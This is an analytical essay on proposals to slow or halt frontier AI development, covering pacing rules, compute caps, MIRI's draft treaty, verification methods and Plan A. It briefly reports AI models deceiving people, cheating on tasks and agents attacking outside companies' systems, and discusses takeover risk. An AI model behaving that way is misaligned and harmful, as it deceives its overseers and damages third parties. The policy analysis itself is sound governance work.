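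Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping AI work, from "green-lighting", which means approving further work once it is safe enough. Many proposals for a halt cover stopping in much more detail than approval. He would prefer rules that apply at each new level of capability, as some companies' safety policies do, to one long pause that is supposed to end with the problem solved. At each level, people would decide whether waiting longer was still worthwhile.

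Approval is much harder between countries than within one. An American company can show its methods to an American regulator and expect them to stay secret. If it had to show them to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that the methods would reach China. Secret projects could then use them, which would shorten the slowdown the body was meant to protect.

Carlsmith expects an international slowdown to last years rather than decades, mainly because algorithms keep improving. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years (8 × log₂(10) months), and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Catching up would take longer if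 the pause slowed research on algorithms, and less time if AI sped it up. Governments could tighten their limits on compute as methods improved. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, which would be the most valuable years for safety research.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei opposes a pause but has come to a similar view about the value of time. He writes that slowing down to study the models of 2023 would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, because they can deceive people, cheat on tasks and carry out cyberattacks.

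He also thinks the danger is close. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, he worried that a swarm of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought such a swarm might be possible in 6 to 12 months and could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The comparison with bacteria is a good reason to think that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about dangerous models, but the time could still have been useful. Amodei now says that pacing would also give the public time to deliberate about AI. Governments could have begun that deliberation, and the work on inspection, three years earlier.

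His plan of September 2026 has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, roughly the access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Banks sometimes host government supervisors in a similar way.
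2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and by late November it had begun working with evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

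Anthropic also acted on its own, adopting a 14-day version of the waiting period, which it calls an experiment, and postponing a training run. The postponement was the main news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

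### What two years might be worth

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if built now, and that two years of safety work would cut the chance to 13%. The delay would reduce the risk by 7 percentage points, or 3.5 a year. That benefit has to be weighed against the deaths from other causes during the wait and the risk that some other disaster would strike first.

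Carlsmith puts the yearly death rate at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at roughly 0.1%. He thinks the 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's timing model is too high.

If somebody builds superintelligence now, the chance of surviving the launch is 80%. If everyone waits two years, a person alive today has to survive the wait and then the launch, so the chance is 0.9925² × 0.87, or 85.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs. The last column gives the chance that humanity as a whole survives both the wait and the launch.

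| Risk after two years of work | Person alive now, 0.75% yearly death rate | Person alive now, 2.5% yearly death rate | Humanity, 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait: 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 19% | 79.8% | 77.0% | 80.8% |
| 17% | 81.8% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| 13% | 85.7% | 82.7% | 86.8% |

Waiting is better in every column if the risk falls to 13%. If it falls only to 19%, waiting is better for humanity as a whole but slightly worse for people alive now. The result therefore depends mostly on how much two years of work would reduce the risk, and less on the starting level. For example, a fall from 60% to 53% would also justify the wait in every column.

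Carlsmith estimates that a delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes safe superintelligence would eliminate all other deaths and disasters.

The same reasoning counts against some supporters of a halt. Carlsmith criticises people who would hold AI back even if the risk were 1% or less, or who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. If the risk were 1% now, even a two-year wait that eliminated it would lower the survival chances of people alive today, because about 1.5% of them would die in the meantime. Humanity as a whole would still gain if the risk fell below about 0.8%.

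The table also leaves out rivals. Suppose a delay brought a chance *x* that a less careful developer would build superintelligence first, and that this would carry a 40% chance of catastrophe. The overall risk would then be 13% + 27% × *x*, which is below 20% if *x* is less than about 26%. So a delay could be worthwhile even with a considerable chance of losing the lead, unless the rival's victory would be terrible in some other way. Carlsmith thinks a permanent authoritarian regime might be terrible in this way, and that people who work on AI safety have often been too quick to ignore the possibility.

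There are two reasons to think that a slowdown in the United States would leave *x* fairly small. The first is that it would also slow China, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The second is that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought. As AI does more of the research, more compute means more automated researchers and more experiments. That advantage could shrink if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed.

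Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that an authority strong enough to hold every country back could abuse its power, especially if it also controlled the most advanced AI. This risk is harder to put into numbers. A domestic regulator poses little of this danger, and a company that slows down alone poses almost none.

### What researchers would do with the time

A fall of 7 points in two years is plausible, but the evidence for any particular figure is weak. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) compares scenarios with different amounts of time for safety work. The estimated risk of an AI takeover is 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. In the two intermediate scenarios, the US government secures one to three years, or a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. These figures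 are one researcher's judgement. The scenarios also differ in political support and in how hard people work on safety, so extra time accounts for only part of the difference in risk.

Some safety work is slow because researchers have to repeat it. Researchers at Anthropic describe a procedure in which they audit a model several times during its development, using many methods at once. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change their plans. A company in a hurry is more likely to stop at the first version that passes.

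Other problems take a long time to show up. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives as examples the behaviour of large groups of agents, models with memory, and models that work on long tasks. Ten days of testing may reveal little about what an agent does in its third week. The post therefore suggests a minimum testing period that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90.

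Carlsmith expects AI to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. A slowdown would then have to leave alignment researchers enough compute and access to fairly capable models, and a complete shutdown of advanced AI would leave them neither. The timing also matters. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers pausing as soon as people might lose control of any smarter AI. For a company with a limited lead, it favours accepting some of that risk at earlier stages to save time for a later stage, when people prepare to hand work over to AI.

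Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would instead use the time to raise human intelligence, and then have the enhanced humans solve alignment. Carlsmith thinks this would probably take more than a decade if it relied on biological brains. Copying human brains into computers might be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this. A delay of a year or two, though useful for studying AI models, would do little for a plan like this.

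Some of the benefit people expect from a delay might be available without one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% under a more pessimistic assumption. New capabilities still arrive on the same dates. The best allocation rule that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.

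This is a good argument for spending more on safety now, whatever happens to the pace of development. It is a weaker argument against a long slowdown, because Gan's regulator sets a limit on how late any capability may arrive. The model also depends on an assumption about how effectively extra compute improves safety, which nobody has measured.

No one has compared two otherwise similar AI programmes where one had more time. The closest thing to evidence is the record since 2023. Safety researchers had more than three years between the first open letter and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and companies were still training models that attacked outside systems. But capabilities grew quickly throughout, so those years are weak evidence of what researchers could achieve while capabilities stood still or grew slowly.

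People who want a slowdown disagree about how long it should last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project do not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. They want many years, even after allowing for AI's help with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. Amodei's opinion is well informed, but he runs a company that would lose far more from a long stop than from a short slowdown.

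### How much delay the proposed rules would buy

In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. He thought governments would soon try it anyway and might choose a badly designed rule. Since then, researchers have used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much delay several specific rules would cause.

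The model represents AI development as a loop. Compute and labour produce better AI, which then does more of the labour, so progress speeds up. A waiting period weakens the loop because researchers have to keep using an older AI system. Suppose the newest system makes research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and the system from 60 days earlier makes it three times as fast. A 60-day wait would then slow research to three-quarters of its full speed, so six months of work would take eight. Each later system would also arrive late, so the delay would grow over time.

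The AI Futures Project looks at two milestones. The first is AI that can do all AI research as well as the best humans, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
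|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because companies keep doing research with their best older model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not gain the year or two Amodei hopes for.

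These figures are very uncertain, since Lifland gives medians from wide ranges of possible results. The estimates for the 60–90-day rule also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid some of the wait by improving its models in small steps. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

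Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would gain much less time. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The company's other research continues during those weeks, and the training run can then use whatever its staff have learned, which is a small example of overhang.

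At the worked example's rate of 3.5 percentage points a year, a delay of 126 days would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1.2 points, a delay of 37 days by about 0.35 points, and a delay of three days by 0.03. With 8 billion people alive, even 0.35 points is equivalent to 28 million lives. About 6 million people would die of other causes during the 37 days. So if researchers could reduce the risk at that rate, even the 14-day rule would be worth having.

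Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stronger measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project. They would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, including experiments, training runs and the AI systems that help with both. In their example, this work would fall from 64% of a company's compute today to 19%, while serving customers would rise from 19% to 51%, and safety and other harmless research from 4% to 11%.

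They estimate that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by roughly a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up something more lasting, such as MIRI's treaty. Because the limit is a share, a company's research compute could still grow as it bought more chips. If the limit ended, the company could very quickly move compute back from customers to research.

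A limit on research compute would take effect immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate limits on compute as equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Another advantage of compute limits is that an inspector can measure compute without deciding whether a model is safe. Lifland prefers them to Amodei's idea of blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. He supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but thinks disputes over which ones to block are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor.

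Companies would have to report how they use their compute, and outside auditors would have to check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the process on a separate website. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It might cheat by labelling capability research as something else or by using undeclared chips. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%.

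Waiting periods need such reports too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break nearly any rule about AI research.

### Too small, or practice for larger steps

Häggström complained that Anthropic's 14-day wait would add only 84 days of delay. That figure is, if anything, too high, because he assumed no progress during each wait. Gould and Bostock, who assume that research continues with older models, estimate a delay less than half as long.

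Häggström also objects on moral grounds. He says he would normally be very grateful for three extra months of life, but that Anthropic could choose to stop building something that might kill everyone. He believes anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to avoid or delay it, whatever competitors do. His objection therefore applies even if the 14-day rule is better than nothing.

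The main reply is that small steps are practice for larger ones. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a first small step. Lifland, who wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, still calls the wait "non-negligible" and thinks it will be useful practice. A company that has worked under a short wait will know which teams it holds up, which exceptions they ask for, and what the safety testers find in the extra days. A regulator could use that experience to write a rule requiring a longer wait. The AI Futures Project has already suggested that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old.

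This reply is reasonable if longer waits follow soon. If full recursive self-improvement could arrive by mid-2028, as Anthropic researchers have warned, companies and governments have little time to practise. Anthropic's experiment tests only the easy part of the technique, because the company chose the length of the wait and can end it. A harder test would be a 60-day wait that the company could not cancel, with outside auditors checking that nobody used the new model early.

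## The view that a halt can be made to last

Some people who want superintelligence stopped think rival governments could halt its development for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at MIRI, whose draft treaty of November 2025 is the most detailed plan for such a halt. ControlAI, a London campaign group, proposed in 2024 to prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, wants a treaty that would let developers train stronger general models only if they can guarantee the models are safe. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, co-wrote a 2025 paper on using control of chips as a "pause button".

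### If superintelligence would kill its builders

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, including whoever built it. A government that believed this would expect to gain nothing by finishing first. Self-interest alone would give it reason to stop its own companies and everyone else's. In the earlier payoff example, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe this high does far better by halting, as long as its rival halts too.

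The argument can persuade only governments that believe its premise, and many experts think extinction is much less likely. In a survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%.

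Scher and colleagues reply that 10% is enough, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good reason to want a halt, but at 10%, self-interest alone no longer ensures that a government will halt whatever its rivals do. If it thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, it will halt only when it is confident that its rivals have halted too. A halt therefore depends more on inspection when governments are less certain of disaster.

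### MIRI's draft treaty

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The draft sets limits on training and on chips. It counts chips in units of the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

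| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
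| Keeping connected AI chips | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Declared and monitored sites only |

The limits on chips would make the limits on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a small cluster could not easily break the ban. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

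The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and to leave room for better methods. The separate limit on older models covers the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so governments could not recall every copy, but they could stop companies from improving the models much further. The technical body could exempt safe projects, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, from the main limit.

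To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared sites, though owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a slower schedule. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters would take two years. The 120-day deadline therefore looks unrealistic for small clusters, although large ones hold most of the world's AI chips.

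Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Few companies could evade them, because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The Council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. This includes research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, as well as teaching or publishing prohibited work. Scher and colleagues regret having to include the ban. They argue that without the ban, home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery,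 could continue.

US and Chinese officials would enforce the research ban by interviewing former AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

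Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Council approved the request, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would receive more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's data for their own intelligence work, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

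A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council could then order closer monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. That party would have to explain its aims publicly, keep its response proportionate and stop once the threat had gone. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government, and other parties would promise not to retaliate.

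Countries that did not join would need special permission to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also face Protective Actions if they tried to build superintelligence, even though they had never agreed to the rules. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join.

The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would also remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could go further by installing switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

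The conditions for lifting the restrictions are still open to debate, but they might include a long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. Scher and colleagues therefore want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, and expect people to build it eventually.

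### What the drafters admit

Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will for this treaty. In mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt. They predict that leaders will act once they understand the danger, and propose a gradual approach that starts with joint declarations and exchanges of information. They also admit that the treaty would end the United States' lead in AI, which would make it hard for the US government to accept.

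They describe their numerical limits as guesses. They take past treaties as evidence that governments can agree to such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI. The treaty might fail if a country outside it built superintelligence, or if a member did so in secret. Leaders might eventually have to choose between the risk that a hidden project would succeed and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

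New methods could also make the treaty fail. Limits on large training runs would do little to stop a different kind of AI that needed far less compute, and such a breakthrough might come without warning. Scher and colleagues therefore expect the treaty's chances to get worse the longer governments wait.

### What inspectors could and could not detect

Some ways of verifying a halt are far more reliable than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheater is a well-resourced government. The table combines the paper's findings with the estimates in the draft treaty.

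| Breach | How detectable it is | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A secret site with 100,000 AI chips | Easy to detect | Satellite images, heat and electricity use |
| A secret site with 10,000 | Probably easy | The same, with sales records |
| A secret site with 1,000 | Unclear | Sales records, interviews and inspections |
| A secret site with fewer than 100 | Possibly very hard | Whistleblowers and smuggling investigations |
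| A banned training run at a declared site | Detectable with physical access, though hard against a determined state | Limits on connections between chips, and repeat runs of declared work |
| Secret research by a few people | Hard | Interviews and whistleblowers |
| Dangerous use of an existing model | Hard | Monitoring of everything the model does |

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Scher and Thiergart trust chip tracking more than searches for secret buildings, because many small sites could work together on one training run. A country might already have a hidden supply of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China.

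A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days, but a run 100 times larger would take the same cluster more than three years. Small clusters would be much more dangerous if researchers found ways to train powerful models with less compute, which is another reason for the ban on research.

At a declared site, inspectors would need to tell training from ordinary use. Chips exchange huge amounts of data while they train a model together, whereas a model answering questions mostly takes in and sends out text. One promising method is therefore to allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment.

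Inspectors could also ask the operator for a log of everything the chips did, then repeat part of the work to check that the results match. They would need to do this on a computer that neither side could use to steal the other's secrets. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a discouraging precedent. American inspectors spent two decades X-raying containers outside a Russian missile factory, but the two countries never agreed on a chip design both could trust.

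Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they allowed enough physical access, but most of the methods they discuss still need years of research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a scientific briefing, identifies compute as one of the most promising things to verify. Harack's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also finds workable approaches. He expects rules for mobile devices, such as AI-enabled weapons, to face the worst political difficulties, but a halt on frontier training would not need to cover those devices.

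These assessments are more encouraging about training than about the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 this hardly mattered to them, because it was not obvious that the models of the time could do much to advance superintelligence. By Amodei's account, AI has since become better at building its successors, so a treaty signed now would also have to check how existing models are used. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on use would be more invasive. The ban on large training runs would still help, because it would stop researchers from testing new ideas at full scale.

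### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants a similar agreement but expects it to last for less time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026, is a fictional account of what the group thinks governments should do. In it, American and Chinese leaders make a deal in the late 2020s, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the main steps of this "Plan A" in *Introducing Plan A*:

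1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They find existing chips from sales records and the size of data centres. The project thinks they could trace about 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.
4. From the early 2030s, they let companies train stronger models up to a shared limit, which both countries raise at the same time.
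5. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Under heavy guard, these systems work on alignment and other problems until people trust AI enough to go further.

Plan A is therefore a slowdown that includes a long pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The plan relies on AI below superintelligence to produce great wealth and medical cures in the meantime.

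The plan's supporters accept much of the delay argument. Alexander expects the agreement to break down if nothing comes of it for 50 years. He also worries about the chips that auditors would miss. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander reports that a secret project with about this much compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. He also expects that better chips and algorithms will one day let small groups train dangerous AI on equipment no better than a university's. He therefore thinks governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

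The MIRI draft would ban publication of the most dangerous research, while Plan A would make companies publish their methods so that nobody could keep a breakthrough secret. A commenter on the project's launch post objected that open publication would help someone discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo's side replied that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

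Another commenter pointed out a weakness in secrecy. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any such algorithm, and either could then run it in secret. For the shared-survival argument to hold the deal together after that, each government would have to be frightened enough to hold back without being able to check on the other. The commenter called this "a significantly higher bar" than the fear needed to sign a deal with inspections.

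*Additional research for Plan A* also reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that the plan builds up "dry tinder". The world would have far more chips by the 2030s, a very large overhang that companies could quickly turn to building stronger AI if the deal collapsed. One possible answer is to restrict the supply of chips instead and let research on algorithms continue at the slower pace that fewer chips would impose. A participant in the launch discussion guessed that such a plan could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

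In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that better inspection would produce a deal. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States kept a decisive lead, China would see the agreement as a way to hold it back. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thinks the United States would then have more reason to.

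Friedman's objection is strong, and it also applies to the MIRI draft. Each side can use verification to check whether the other is complying, but the two must still agree on how to share the gains and who will be ahead when the halt ends. The shared-survival argument makes these questions less important only if both governments are very afraid of superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project calls MIRI's proposal for a longer halt "Plan S" and thinks it might even be better than Plan A. Lifland would accept either plan as the result of talks with China.

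### How long "only a delay" could be

Suppose a halt depends on five parties and ends as soon as one leaves. If each has the same chance *h* of leaving in any year, and they decide independently, the chance that the halt lasts *n* years is (1 − *h*)⁵ⁿ.

| Yearly chance that each party leaves | Halt survives 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Time until failure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
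| 5% | 8% | 0.2% | Almost 0% | 3 years |
| 2% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | 7 years |
| 0.5% | 78% | 53% | 29% | 28 years |
| 0.1% | 95% | 88% | 78% | 139 years |

Every halt in the table ends eventually, so the delay argument is correct about all of them. But a government that reduced each party's chance of leaving from 2% to 0.5% would probably extend a halt from a few years to a generation. If alignment researchers need 20 years, the longer halt could give them enough time to finish.

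A halt is also more likely to last if fewer parties have to stay in it. If only the United States and China had to stay, and each had a 2% chance of leaving each year, the halt would have a 67% chance of lasting ten years. Falling costs would make a halt less likely to last, because more countries could build superintelligence. With five parties that each have a 0.5% chance of leaving each year, a halt has a 61% chance of lasting 20 years, but that falls to 47% if the number of parties doubles to ten after the first decade.

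Nobody knows the real rates, and they would change over time. Alexander's own examples range from the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, to the START agreements between the United States and Russia, which held for a few decades. The formula also treats each departure as independent. If a crisis drove several parties out at once, the halt would last somewhat longer than the table suggests for the same individual rates, because fewer separate events could end it. A country that cheated in secret would not appear to have left.

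Developing superintelligence would still take time after a treaty ended. Scher and colleagues think that if countries had dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, one that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against requiring this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI while the treaty lasted. Their draft treaty keeps the chips, so a country that seized its own data centres could move much faster.

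### Surveillance, force and concentrated power

Critics of Plan A have called it a "global panopticon". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares its rules for chips to US rules for drugs such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules would not affect phones and laptops. By the project's estimate, training one frontier model on phones and computers would require linking 5–10% of the world's supply, which nobody could do in secret.

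Alexander concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. Consumer electronics production might eventually grow so much that governments would have to tax it or require chips that cannot train AI. After 2030, the plan would stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He calls this a real loss of freedom, though he thinks companies might have stopped giving away such expensive models by then.

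His comparison is convincing for chips but much less reassuring about the MIRI draft, under which officials would track researchers' careers and governments would punish people for prohibited work in mathematics and computer science. Scher and colleagues answer that unrestricted research would be worse, because it could eventually force governments either to monitor home computers or to give up the halt. Their rules would burden thousands of specialists to avoid watching billions of people. This is a reasonable defence if officials can keep the list of banned subjects short, but they would have to keep extending it if new kinds of AI looked promising.

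The use of force is a harder problem, because a strike on a data centre could start a war and a government could use the fear of superintelligence as a pretext for an attack. Scher and colleagues reply that states already take such action, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think that open rules would deter cheats better than an unspoken threat and make abuse easier to recognise. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both do, so neither could bomb the other's data centres with the same confidence, even if both had promised not to retaliate. Each would deter the other from cheating mainly by threatening to resume development, which works only if it detects cheating early.

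The MIRI draft also gives two governments great power over everyone else. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. It would also review any Protective Action, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues would let the Council grow, and they suggest safeguards such as openness and narrow legal powers. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

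That last reply assumes that somebody could control superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues themselves think unlikely with present methods. It addresses readers who worry more about dictatorship than extinction. A better answer is that officials enforcing the MIRI treaty would control chips and inspections but would have no superintelligence to use against anyone. Carlsmith's greatest worry, an authority that also controls the most advanced AI, is therefore a stronger objection to Plan A than to the treaty, because under Plan A governments would oversee very large numbers of systems as capable as the best human minds.

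Plan A's answer is to spread those systems widely. The project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Alexander is less hopeful, warning that a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the rule that makes companies publish their methods.

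## Whether one company or country should stop first

Neither the MIRI treaty nor Plan A can start until the American and Chinese governments agree to it. But a company could stop its own work without waiting for a treaty, and a country could stop every company within its borders. In the autumn of 2026, people who broadly agree about the danger of superintelligence fell out over whether anyone should do this. Scott Alexander, who had helped to write *AI 2040*, published a post against an idea he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which has three parts:

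- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to go on without it.
- Employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects others, such as China, to carry on.

Alexander adds that supporters of SURA have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

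### Alexander's argument

As Mowshowitz summarises it, the argument goes like this:

1. A global pause would be best. Alexander calls any attempt at one "Plan A", so the name also covers MIRI's longer halt.
2. A global pause probably won't happen. Much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in "Plan C", his name for everything else.
3. Plan C depends on having companies that care about alignment at the frontier, with people inside them who care about it too.
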